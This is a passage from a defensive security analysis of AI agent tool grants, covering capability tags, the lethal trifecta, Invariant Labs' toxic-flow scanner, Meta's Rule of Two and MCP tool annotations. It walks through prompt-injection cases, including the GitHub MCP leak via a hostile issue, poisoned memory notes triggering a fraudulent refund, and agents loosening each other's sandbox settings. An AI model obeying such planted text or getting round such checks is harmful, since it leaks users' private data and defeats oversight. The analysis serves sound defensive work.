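- **Leak rule:** untrusted input, private data and egress.
- **Lasting-change rule:** untrusted input and persistent write.
- **Code rule:** untrusted input and execution.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) studies closures of this kind in a more general setting, where the analyst forbids certain capabilities and calls a set safe if its closure contains none of them. Removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set, but combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*, *v* and a forbidden *f*, where *u* and *v* together yield *f* but neither does alone. An agent with only *u* or only *v* is safe, but an agent with both can reach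 *f*. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this phenomenon for decades and that the counterexample is deliberately simple. Still, it shows that when several MCP servers are connected to one host, a clean review of each server does not establish that the combination is safe.

Edges that need two capabilities at once are another reason *S* is a set. In an ordinary graph, each arrow runs from one point to another, so an arrow from *u* to *f* would wrongly suggest that *u* was enough. PMapper avoids this by checking for all the permissions a technique needs before it draws an arrow. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6%. None of these runs was an attack, so the figure indicates how often tools depend on each other, not how often they are dangerous together.

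### Tagging the eight tools

The assistant can read the web and the user's mail, search company files and a customer database, send messages, create calendar entries, save notes and run short programs.

| Tool | Untrusted input | Private data | Execution | Persistent write | Egress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web_fetch` | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| `read_mail` | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| `read_files` | | ✓ | | | |
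| `query_customers` | | ✓ | | | |
| `send_mail` | | | | | ✓ |
| `create_event` | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| `write_note` | | | | ✓ | |
| `run_code` | | | ✓ | | |

The calendar tool has the egress tag because it can invite people from outside the company, who receive whatever text is in the invitation. The code tool runs in a sandbox with no access to the network or to files, so it has only the execution tag.

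Anthropic's documentation page *Web fetch tool* warns of data exfiltration when Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. It describes restricting Claude to addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained, and adds that some risk remains. The leak of a user's name, city and employer described earlier shows why. Willison (2026) explains that the tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could offer a series of links and learn something from each one the agent chose. Even with that route closed, an analyst should be slow to remove the egress tag from a tool that contacts outside websites.

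Together, the eight tools have all five tags, so all three rules flag the assistant. Its owner learns very little from this about what to fix. Counting findings is more useful. A finding is one way of choosing a tool for each tag in a rule, and the same tool can be chosen for two tags if it has both.

For the leak rule, two tools provide untrusted input, three provide private data and three provide egress, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 findings. For the lasting-change rule, two sources of untrusted input and two tools with persistent write make 2 × 2 = 4. The code rule adds 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 24 findings.

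One of the 18 leak findings has `web_fetch` as the source of untrusted input, `read_files` as the source of private data and `send_mail` as the way out. But `web_fetch` can also send data out, so the agent can leak a file with just `web_fetch` and `read_files`. Adding a third tool to that pair only creates another version of the same problem.

Spera's minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed, get rid of this duplication. The 18 leak findings come down to five pairs:

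- `web_fetch` with `read_mail`, `read_files` or `query_customers`
- `read_mail` with `send_mail` or `create_event`

Across all three rules there are ten such pairs, and every one includes `web_fetch` or `read_mail`. This is a much better guide to repair than the number 24, which mostly reflects how many tools duplicate each other's functions. Even an agent with a single leak finding could lose the whole customer database. Finding minimal sets can take a lot of computation in general. Spera proves that even checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known for every case. With eight tools and three short rules, a person can find them by hand.

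### Why a repair has to empty one leg

To get the number of findings under a rule, count the tools that supply each of its tags and multiply the counts. The result is zero only if at least one tag has no tools supplying it. If three tools supply a tag and the owner removes two, the third can still complete the combination.

| Change to the grant | Leak | Lasting change | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
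| None | 18 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Drop `send_mail` and `create_event` | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Drop `web_fetch` | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Drop `read_mail` | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Drop `web_fetch` and `read_mail` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an owner worried about leaks removes only the two tools that obviously send things to other people, the assistant can still use `web_fetch` to leak any file it can read. Removing them eliminates more than half the findings, but the assistant can no longer send messages or invitations, which are useful functions.

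Dropping `web_fetch` alone leaves nine findings, because strangers can still reach the assistant by email. If the owner also drops `read_mail`, no remaining tool supplies untrusted input. All three rules require that tag, so none can match. The assistant can still search files, query the database, send messages and run code, but it may not be useful enough to keep if it can't read mail.

Changing settings can be a better compromise. Suppose the owner drops `web_fetch`, keeps `read_mail`, and restricts `send_mail` and `create_event` to colleagues. If those restrictions hold, no tool provides egress and the leak findings disappear. Three findings remain, two for lasting changes and one for code. A hostile email could still lead the assistant to save a misleading note or fill the calendar with false meetings, but it could not get customer records out of the company. Many offices would accept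 that risk. The restrictions need testing, though, since the Copilot Cowork flaw let data escape through messages sent only to the user.

Removing a tool by name can also fail if the agent has another way to get the same effect. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined the tools in one coding-agent session and grouped them by their effects. For half the groups, removing the named tools did not reduce what the agent could reach. The tools in one group could start another agent. If the new agent has the same tools as the original, blocking that group does not change the closure, because the original agent can already do everything the new one could. The evidence is thin, since it covers a single session and an agent classified the tools from the tools' descriptions. The paper recommends recomputing the closure after each repair to check whether the capability is gone, and this advice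 does not depend on the exact fraction.

Instructing the model is no substitute for removing tools. Telling the assistant never to email customer data may well make a leak less likely, but it leaves every capability tag in place. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however capable or evasive it is. The paper also suggests setting permissions for each task, so that removing tools limits the agent's useful work less. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions as each task comes in, which would be impractical for human staff. The office assistant could have `web_fetch` while it researches a supplier and lose it before it opens the customer database.

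### Settings and labels that change the result

The total of 24 depends on two assumptions that an ordinary office could easily get wrong.

The first is that nobody outside the company writes anything in the customer database. But many companies let customers fill in delivery instructions or describe a complaint. If `query_customers` returns that text, it needs the untrusted input tag as well as the private data tag. There are then three sources of untrusted input, and the total rises to 27 + 6 + 3 = 36. Dropping `web_fetch` and `read_mail` no longer solves the problem, because seven findings remain, all of which begin with something a customer typed.

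The other assumption is that `run_code` has no network access. If it can reach the open internet, code can download a stranger's text and send data out, so the tool gains untrusted input and egress. The leak rule then has 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 findings, the lasting-change rule has six and the code rule has three, for 45 in total. After the owner drops `web_fetch` and `read_mail`, nine remain.

| Condition | All eight tools | Without `web_fetch` and `read_mail` |
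|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 24 | 0 |
| Customers can write database fields | 36 | 7 |
| `run_code` has network access | 45 | 9 |

Real products have settings that make this difference. Anthropic tells organizations that with network access off, Claude can still run code and build spreadsheets, but nothing can leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one line in a configuration file turns on network access for commands in the usual local mode of Codex, its coding agent. Willison quotes OpenAI's warning that internet access brings risks of prompt injection and exfiltration, which correspond to the two new tags.

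OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes two intermediate settings for the cloud version of Codex: a list of permitted domains, and an option to allow only request types that normally fetch information rather than submit it. These settings block some ways of sending data out, but a permitted request can still carry data in its URL. Whether the egress tag can be removed depends mainly on who controls the permitted domains.

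Commands in the Claude Code sandbox can write to the working directory by default, so a tool with those settings would need the persistent write tag. If the office assistant's `run_code` had open access to both the network and private files, it would hold all five tags and meet all three rules by itself. The total would be 60, and no repair could bring it to zero without changing `run_code`.

A restriction on one tool may not apply to the agent's other tools. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in file and web tools, or the MCP servers it connects to. A list of permitted domains for shell commands therefore does not limit the web-fetching tool, and an analyst would be wrong to remove the egress tag from the whole agent because the settings showed "sandbox on". The sandbox is also off by default. When a command fails inside it, Claude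 may retry the command outside, subject to the session's approval rules, unless the operator has disabled such retries.

The calculation depends on accurate tags. Jiang and colleagues built a system that restricts where data can go while an agent is working, using a description of each tool that someone has to write beforehand. In their tests, it blocked every attack when it used expert descriptions, but 27.3% when it used naive ones. Their system works differently from a check of the tool grant, but both rely on someone recognizing, for example, that a calendar invitation can carry a message out.

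Even correct tags go out of date. One cause is what Surapani and colleagues call tool-set drift, where an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments, or a server changes what its tools do. They recommend approving the agent again when this happens. In the office example, turning on network access for `run_code` would raise the total from 24 to 45 without adding a tool.

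### Splitting the work between two agents

Suppose the owner tries to avoid the leak by splitting the work between two agents. A web agent has `web_fetch` and `write_note`. A file agent has `read_files`, `send_mail` and a tool for reading the saved notes. The note-reading tool has no tags, on the assumption that only the company's own agents write notes.

Neither the web agent nor the file agent meets the leak rule. The web agent has untrusted input, egress and persistent write but no private data, while the file agent has private data and egress but no untrusted input.

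The assumption about the notes is wrong, because the web agent may copy a stranger's text into a note, which the file agent will then read. The analyst can represent this as an escalation edge that gives the file agent untrusted input if the web agent has both untrusted input and persistent write. Five of the ten possible pairs of agent and tag are present at the start. Closure adds a sixth, untrusted input for the file agent, and then stops. The file agent now has all three parts of the leak rule, so a hostile web page can lead it to email a private file to an outsider, even though the file agent never visits the web.

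The web agent already broke one rule before anyone drew the edge, because it combines untrusted input with persistent write. The harm from a few bad notes depends on who reads them, but a reviewer might have assumed they were harmless and dismissed the finding. The persistent write tag does not record who reads the notes, so the analyst has to find out where each tool writes and which agents read from there. `create_event` would produce the same edge if the file agent read the calendar.

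The direction matters too. Here the file agent cannot write notes, so private data has no route back to the web agent. If both agents could read and write them, the web agent would gain private data and could leak it through `web_fetch`, and the leak rule would flag both. (An edge in this map is either present or absent, though some models of several agents give their links weights.)

The edge can also connect an agent to itself at a later time. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examines coding agents that keep memory files. The result of a tool call normally disappears when the session ends, but an attacker may get the agent to save it in a file it will load after a restart, or even in a different project. Chu describes a hypothetical help-desk agent that processes a customer's receipt containing hidden text and stores a false rule about refunds. Six weeks later, another session retrieves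 the rule and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, and the logs of both sessions look routine.

Dropping `web_fetch` and `read_mail` from the original assistant brought its findings to zero, but only for a session that starts without old notes. If the host loads notes that the assistant wrote while it still had those tools, they count as a source of untrusted input, and seven findings return: four leaks, two lasting changes and one for code. To complete the repair, the owner also has to delete or review the old notes.

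Notes are only one kind of shared storage. Santra and colleagues describe three tools that are each harmless on their own. One keeps an access key in shared memory, another writes that memory to a log, and a third uploads the log to a debugging service. Together they send the key to a company that never needed it. *Reachability, Not Observation* points out that scheduled tasks can have a similar effect, since an agent that looks idle during an inspection may already have arranged to act later.

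Some edges lead to wider permissions rather than hostile text. Anthropic warns that if an operator turns off the sandbox's file restrictions and lets commands run without approval, a command can change settings or startup files to give itself more access on the next run. Johann Rehberger showed that two coding agents on the same computer could be tricked into loosening each other's settings (Willison, 2025), so preventing each agent from editing its own settings does not remove that edge.

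The owner can repair the two-agent system by cutting the edge or by removing the tools that meet one condition of the file agent's leak rule. Removing `write_note` from the web agent cuts the edge, but then the agents can't share their work. Removing `send_mail` from the file agent keeps the notes and takes away its only way to send data out, and a person can send the finished message. The owner could also replace free text with a short form in which the web agent picks a supplier from a fixed list and enters a price. A hostile page may well make the price wrong, but the form leaves little room for instructions.

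## The toxic-flow scanner and Meta's Rule of Two

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs got an agent to leak private data using only GitHub's official MCP server, which supplied all three tags in the office example's leak rule. Their firm's automated analyzer, which searches for such combinations, had found the weakness. That October Meta published a rule that developers can apply without any software.

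### The GitHub leak

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who has one public repository and several private ones, and who has connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to the GitHub server. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, on the public repository, so the attacker files one containing hidden instructions. The attack begins only when the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, which is a routine request for a project owner.

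In the demonstration, the agent read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one, where anybody could read it. The pull request included the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and details of their private projects. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, which was very recent at the time.

| What the agent did | Tag |
|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | Untrusted input |
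| Read the private repositories | Private data |
| Opened a pull request in the public repository | Egress and persistent write |

No step in the attack violated a permission. GitHub lets strangers file issues on public repositories, and it lets owners read their own private code and open pull requests in their own projects. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent could do what the owner could. None of the tools was malicious either, unlike the fake random-facts server in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration. Invariant therefore called the problem architectural and said GitHub alone could not solve it by patching the server.

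Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow" instead.

Invariant's remedy was a policy that limits each session to one repository. The tags of the GitHub tools depend on the repository they are used on. A file reader, for example, exposes private data only if the agent points it at a private repository. The policy compares the repository in each call with those in earlier calls and stops the agent if they differ, so an agent that has read public issues cannot then open private code. However, a developer who needs to fix an application and a library in separate repositories has to use two sessions. The policy also covers only the GitHub tools it lists. If the agent also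 had a mail reader, it could copy private mail into a public pull request without accessing a second repository.

In August 2025, GitHub added a different control, which scans for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This prevents a serious kind of theft, but it would probably have missed most of what leaked in Invariant's demonstration, because a salary and a plan to move abroad do not look like access tokens.

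### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025) released a preview of the method behind its analyzer, toxic flow analysis, on July 29, 2025, as part of its free scanner, MCP-scan. By then the firm belonged to the security company Snyk. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would cause a security violation, even though each tool in it may be harmless individually. The analysis has three steps:

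1. It builds a graph of the agent's tools and the sequences in which the agent might call them.
2. It attaches properties to the tools: how far to trust what a tool returns, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could serve as a sink, meaning a way to send data out.
3. It looks for sequences that would do harm and scores them.

An analyst can account for every possible combination of tools without checking each one separately. Invariant argues that all of them have to be considered, because nobody knows in advance which tools the model will choose. Eight tools have 256 combinations, and forty have about a trillion. As in the office example, one check of the full set shows whether there is a problem. The smaller combinations matter only for telling the owner which tools are responsible. Meeting a rule with three tags never takes more than three tools, and forty tools have only 10,700 combinations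 of three or fewer.

Scores help an owner decide which flows to deal with first. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* lists four scoring factors: how the organization classifies the data, how easy the flow is to exploit, how much the agent can access, and what kind of sink the flow ends in. A flow that could send production passwords to any web address should score far above one that could send harmless metadata to an internal system. Snyk doesn't give the factors' weights, so an outsider cannot reproduce a score or judge whether a high one deserves more attention than a low one.

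The same article points out that if the person talking to the agent is untrusted, the agent's reply is itself a sink. For example, a support chatbot on a public website might have a customer database query as its only tool. Its tool tags would show only access to private data. But a stranger types the messages and reads the answers, so the chat window supplies both untrusted input and egress. The analyst therefore needs to tag the conversation as well as the tools.

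Invariant describes the method as a hybrid that can also use data from deployed agents. This data could correct the graph where a tool's real behaviour differs from its description. But it can't show that an unused path is safe, since an attacker may be the first to use it.

### The rules TF001 and TF002

The scanner reports its findings as codes, and Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two for toxic flows.

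| Code | Name | Tools required |
|---|---|---|
| TF001 | Data Leak Toxic Flow | Untrusted content tool, private data tool and public sink tool |
| TF002 | Destructive Toxic Flow | Untrusted content tool and destructive tool |

An untrusted content tool may return malicious output, for example when it reads other people's web pages. A private data tool exposes private data to the agent, for example by reading a file on the user's machine. A public sink tool can get information back to the attacker, directly in a message or by publishing it. A destructive tool does something irreversible that could cause damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. One tool can fill several of these roles.

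Both are combination rules, like most of Kirin's rules for Android apps. TF001 is the lethal trifecta and matches the leak rule in the office example. TF002 is narrower than the lasting-change rule because it requires irreversible damage, while the lasting-change rule's persistent write tag requires only a change that outlasts the session. TF001 would match all 18 leaks among the office assistant's 24 findings. TF002 would match none of the other six, because an owner can delete a false note or calendar entry, and the code tool runs in a sandbox with nothing to destroy.

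This narrowness avoids a tiresome number of alerts, since nearly every assistant that reads mail can also save something. But a false note, though easy to delete, can mislead every session that loads it until somebody notices the error.

The scanner has separate codes for hostile text in a tool's own description, so neither rule needs to cover it. The scanner reports an injection in a description as E001, a description that refers to another server's tool as E002, and a description that has changed since an earlier scan as W003. The server in the WhatsApp demonstration rewrote its own description, which is the sort of case W003 addresses.

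### How Agent Scan assigns its labels

MCP-scan is now called Snyk Agent Scan. It searches the user's machine for the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, connects to the MCP servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. According to Snyk, it runs some checks locally and sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk's service for the rest. Snyk does not explain how that service classifies a tool as, for instance, a public sink.

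Because the scanner works from tool descriptions, it can handle a server whose code is unpublished. But descriptions can omit facts that affect how a tool should be classified. The GitHub server's description of its file reader would normally be the same for a user whose access token opens every private repository and one whose token opens a single public project, although the file reader is a private data tool only for the first user. A supplier may also leave out an important detail, such as that a calendar tool can invite people outside the company.

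Scanning is itself risky, because Agent Scan has to start any server that runs on the user's machine to get the descriptions, and this executes whatever command the configuration file contains. Agent Scan prompts the user for permission before starting each server, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar ones inside a container or a disposable machine.

The two toxic-flow codes kept the same wording from October 2025 to March 2026. An October copy of Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* has no codes for agent skills, and the March version has nine. One of them, W011, is a warning that a skill reads untrusted public content. This is close to the definition of an untrusted content tool, but W011 applies to a single skill and doesn't require a second component. Snyk has since announced plans to retire version 0.5 of the scanner, which reports these codes, and it documents the output of version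 0.6 and later separately. A team whose automated checks search the results for "TF001" may want to check that its version still prints it.

Snyk's README and code reference for the scanner give no error rates for the toxic-flow labels, and neither does Invariant's release post. A rough calculation shows why they would be useful. Suppose the scanner recognized each tag 90% of the time, with independent errors. If a grant had one tool for each of the three tags in TF001, the scanner would flag it 73% of the time (0.9³). The office assistant has two, three and three tools for those tags, so the scanner would flag it about 99% of the time, because a second or third tool can make up for a missed label. Missed labels therefore do the most harm in small grants, including those that a careful owner has already cut down. Large grants are more prone to false alarms, because each extra tool could be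 wrongly labeled.

Soon after the technique's release, the consultancy Thoughtworks called it promising but "still in its early stages" (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025). Without error rates for the scanner, an owner can reasonably treat a warning as a reason to look at a grant, but should not treat a clean result as proof that the grant is safe.

### Meta's three properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, 2025, asks developers to judge the whole agent instead of labelling each tool. It lists three properties:

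- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these in a session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, the agent must not work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

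Property A corresponds to the untrusted input tag. Property B is broader than the private data tag because it includes systems as well as information. Property C combines the persistent write and egress tags. No property corresponds to the execution tag. An agent that runs code would have B, C or both, depending on what the code could reach.

Meta's rule applies only until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, and there was strong evidence that month that they could not. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to each one, in a paper that Willison (2025) reviewed alongside Meta's post in *Prompt injection*. In the original evaluations, attackers had success rates near zero against most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and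 participants in a 500-person contest defeated all 12. Models have become much more resistant since, but Meta did not say what level of resistance would make the rule unnecessary.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, and a spam message could contain instructions to forward private mail to an attacker. Meta proposes three ways to stop this. The bot could read mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which Meta counts as removing C.

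These changes block the attack in the example, but some leave other attacks possible. Meta also warns that an injection could make an agent send phishing messages to the target's friends. If those friends are the bot's trusted recipients, the third change prevents this only if a person checks the drafts. The first change also fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account, because the bot then treats the attacker as a trustworthy sender.

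Meta gives three more examples of agents, each with a control on one property.

| Agent | Unrestricted | Control on the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web researcher | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox, without the user's logged-in sessions |
| Internal coder | B and C | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent reads it |

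The travel assistant can still book a hotel, which changes state. Its owner has kept property C but put it under supervision, so the limit of two applies to what an agent may do unsupervised. The researcher's control is also incomplete, as Meta recognizes, because the user's question may itself contain private information. For example, a user who asks the agent to research a rare illness has told it something that an attacker might try to extract through a hostile web page.

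An agent can also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts by browsing the web with A and C, then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and turns off communication. The switch has to be one-way because the strangers' text is still in the agent's context, and restoring communication would complete the combination. Turning off communication prevents a leak but may not satisfy the rule, because C also includes changing state. A hijacked agent with write access to the internal systems might still damage them. To remove C fully, the developer would have to make that access read-only.

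### Willison's objection and Meta's reply

Meta illustrated the rule with three overlapping circles. It marked the centre, where all three properties meet, as dangerous and originally labelled every overlap between two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but disagreed with that label for the overlap of A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state can do harm without any private data. He also recognised that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

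Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that property B includes access to any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. He said an agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, can write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter" to its user's security. Meta also replaced the label "safe" with "lower risk".

The new label partly addresses the objection, and the reply addresses much of the rest. On Ayzenberg's reading, a company's live website is a sensitive system, so an agent that reads strangers' text and can wipe the website has all three properties. But B now depends on what a change could damage, which a developer has to judge case by case. Two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, one because the website holds nothing secret and the other because the company needs it.

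His reply also covers only security outcomes for the agent's user. Meta's web researcher fills in forms and sends requests to any address while reading pages that strangers wrote. A hostile page could probably get it to submit spam to somebody else's site. The user would lose nothing, and the sandbox would work as intended. Meta lists the spread of spam among the risks its rule does not cover, so this attack does not contradict the rule.

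### Three small grants on which the rules differ

The differences are easiest to see in grants with only two tools. One agent reads mail from anyone and can send mail to anyone. A second reads the same mail but can only save private notes, which it or the user can later delete. A third reads public comments on a company's download page and can permanently delete the page's files, which are all public.

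| Grant | TF001 | TF002 | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` and `send_mail` | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| `read_mail` and `write_note` | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| `read_comments` and `delete_upload` | Not flagged | Flagged | Depends on B |

Both TF001 and the Rule of Two flag the first grant, Email-Bot. A strict reader might also call `send_mail` destructive, because a sent email can't be recalled, but the examples in TF002 suggest that "destructive" means something closer to a lost file or a payment.

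The scanner's rules and Meta's rule give different results for the second grant. The mail is private and strangers write some of it, so `read_mail` supplies both A and B. Saving a note changes state, so the Rule of Two requires supervision. Neither scanner rule applies, because a note isn't sent to anyone outside and the user can delete it. Meta's rule gives the better result if later sessions load the notes, since a hostile email could plant a false one. If only the user ever reads them, requiring supervision seems excessive, because approving every note would be a nuisance with little benefit.

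The third grant reverses the result. TF002 flags it because a stranger's comment could lead the agent to delete every file. The Rule of Two flags it only if the developer counts a public download page as a sensitive system. Ayzenberg's reading suggests that it should count, but a developer who took B to mean only private data would approve the agent.

The lasting-change rule from the office example catches both the second and third grants without requiring anyone to judge how sensitive a system is or whether the owner could undo the damage. But it would also flag an agent that reads web pages and saves bookmarks. An analyst who wants few alarms might start with TF001 and TF002, then add a check on any stored text that later sessions load.

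The scanner can list the tools in each flow, which helps an owner see what to change. Meta's rule produces one result for the agent in a session, but it can cover factors other than tools, such as who is allowed to send the agent a message.

### Whether a flag should forbid the agent

Rules like these flag a large share of the agents that people most want. An assistant is much less useful if it can't read email from strangers, see the user's calendar and send replies. Meta accepts that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the Rule of Two. If most useful agents fail a test, developers may learn to ignore it. Kirin flagged only about 3% of popular apps, so each warning stood out.

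A flagged agent needs a control, but it doesn't have to be forbidden. Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if it is supervised. Snyk suggests blocking only the specific combination that the analysis found. Consistent with this, a sample scanner result in Snyk Labs' *Try Snyk’s Latest Innovations in AI Security* reports an injected tool description as an error and two toxic flows as warnings.

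How well this reply holds up depends on the agent. A maintainer who wants help with public bug reports does not need the agent to read private code at the same time. Giving the agent a token for only the public repository removes the flag and still lets it do its job. In this case, acting on the warning is easy and would have prevented the GitHub leak.

Email-Bot is harder, because one inbox supplies both the strangers' text and the private data. Its owner has to restrict who can write to it, restrict whom it can write to, or approve what it sends. Approval keeps the most functions but is the weakest of the three. Meta acknowledges that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning, and most people in Anthropic's test approved a clearly dangerous command. Meta says that following its framework reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically",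 which is fair for an agent that cannot email strangers, but not for one that relies on a person to read every draft.

The rule comes close to a prohibition when a task needs all three properties and the agent works in the background with nobody to approve its actions. Meta calls this case unsolved and proposes research into using other AI systems as supervisors. In Anthropic's test, an automated classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than people did, but it still missed some. An owner who replaces a human reviewer with a classifier therefore still has to decide how much damage the agent could do when the classifier is wrong.

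## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Snyk's scanner has to infer what a tool can do from its description. MCP lets a server provide some of this information directly, in short labels called tool annotations. The host receives them with the rest of the tool's definition, so it could in principle check for dangerous combinations as soon as a user connects a new server. But the labels cover only part of what this check needs, and the server's own supplier writes them.

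### Four hints and their cautious defaults

The March 2025 revision of the MCP specification added tool annotations. These are a display title and four true-or-false fields, and the Model Context Protocol's schema reference calls all of them hints.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True |
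| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that are not read-only. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) gives the example of an uninstall tool on a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The tool is destructive because it deletes an installed package, and idempotent because uninstalling the same package twice has the same effect as uninstalling it once. The schema reference illustrates the open-world hint by contrasting a web search tool, whose world is open, with a memory tool, whose world is closed.

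Suppliers may leave out any of the hints. By default, a host should then treat the tool as one that might change things, destroy data, do further damage if repeated and reach the outside world. Provided the host follows these defaults, a missing label should lead to some unnecessary prompts but no loss of protection. However, Nuri found that Microsoft's code editor VS Code offers a review of an open-world tool's results only if the supplier has explicitly set the open-world hint to true, so in that case a missing label makes a tool look safer.

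### The office assistant's tools, labelled with hints

The table shows how honest suppliers would label the office assistant's eight tools. It gives the two most informative hints beside the capability tags from the earlier example. `run_code` is labelled read-only on the assumption that its sandbox has no access to files or the network.

| Tool | Read-only | Open-world | Capability tags |
|---|---|---|---|
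| `web_fetch` | Yes | Yes | Untrusted input, egress |
| `read_mail` | Yes | Yes | Untrusted input, private data |
| `read_files` | Yes | No | Private data |
| `query_customers` | Yes | No | Private data |
| `run_code` | Yes | No | Execution |
| `send_mail` | No | Yes | Egress |
| `create_event` | No | Yes | Persistent write, egress |
| `write_note` | No | No | Persistent write |

`web_fetch` and `read_mail` have the same hints, although `web_fetch` can send data to any website and `read_mail` exposes private emails. `run_code` has the same hints as a customer lookup.

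Persistent write comes closest to matching a hint, since a tool that makes lasting changes should not be marked read-only. The match is loose, because `send_mail` is not read-only either, yet it leaves nothing for the agent's later sessions to load. No hint covers execution. The correct labels for an unrestricted command-line tool are destructive, open-world and not read-only, but those are also the defaults, so a host cannot use them to distinguish the tool from a calculator whose supplier added no labels.

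There is also no hint for tools that expose private data. `readOnlyHint` describes what a tool changes, which has little to do with what it reveals. The Kubernetes server has a setting that hides every tool not marked read-only, which cut the list from 23 tools to 15 in Nuri's test. One read-only tool, in a group that is on by default, returns the user's configuration file, including credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could use those credentials to change the cluster, so a tool with an accurate read-only label can create an escalation edge to write access.

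Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, objects that the open-world hint conflates reading untrusted input with sending data out, which are separate parts of the lethal trifecta. Suppose an analyst in the office example knows which three tools expose private data but must infer the other two tags from the open-world hint. Each of the four tools with the hint would count as both a source of untrusted input and a way to send data out, so the leak rule would produce 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 findings instead of the correct 18.

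The fix would also appear to fail. Removing `web_fetch` and `read_mail` eliminates the leak findings, but the analyst would still see eight, because `send_mail` and `create_event` would each appear to bring in strangers' text. The hint can also hide a real source of that text. A company's customer database is a closed domain by most readings, even if customers typed some of its contents.

Suppliers also disagree about what counts as external. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* says the sales software company marks all its tools as open-world because they contact its own backend. According to Nuri, OpenAI's guidance for plugins is that a private workspace isn't open-world just because someone else hosts it. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge that "external" could mean beyond the company network or beyond the user's machine. They advise hosts to treat anything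 a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. That is sensible for a single host, but an analyst can't compare the hint across suppliers without finding out what each meant by it.

### Labels from the party being labelled

The maintainers' post also recounts a dispute from when the hints were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked how a client could use a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, said, "Clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers". He applied this even to the display title, though he was most concerned about labels that describe what a tool does.

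As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

For a client that follows the defaults, the compromise is very close to Hosmer's position. The client has to disregard a read-only label from an untrusted server, and a destructive label changes nothing because the client already treats tools as destructive by default. The hints are therefore useful only when they come from a server the client trusts.

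Spahr-Summers's doubt is strongest when the supplier is the attacker, because a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. But many prompt injections involve no dishonest supplier. In the GitHub leak, the attacker was a stranger who filed an issue, and GitHub had no reason to mislabel its tools. Accurate labels for private data and for egress could have helped a host detect the combination. Honest suppliers can still make mistakes, and someone has to examine the code to find a mismatch between a label and what the tool does.

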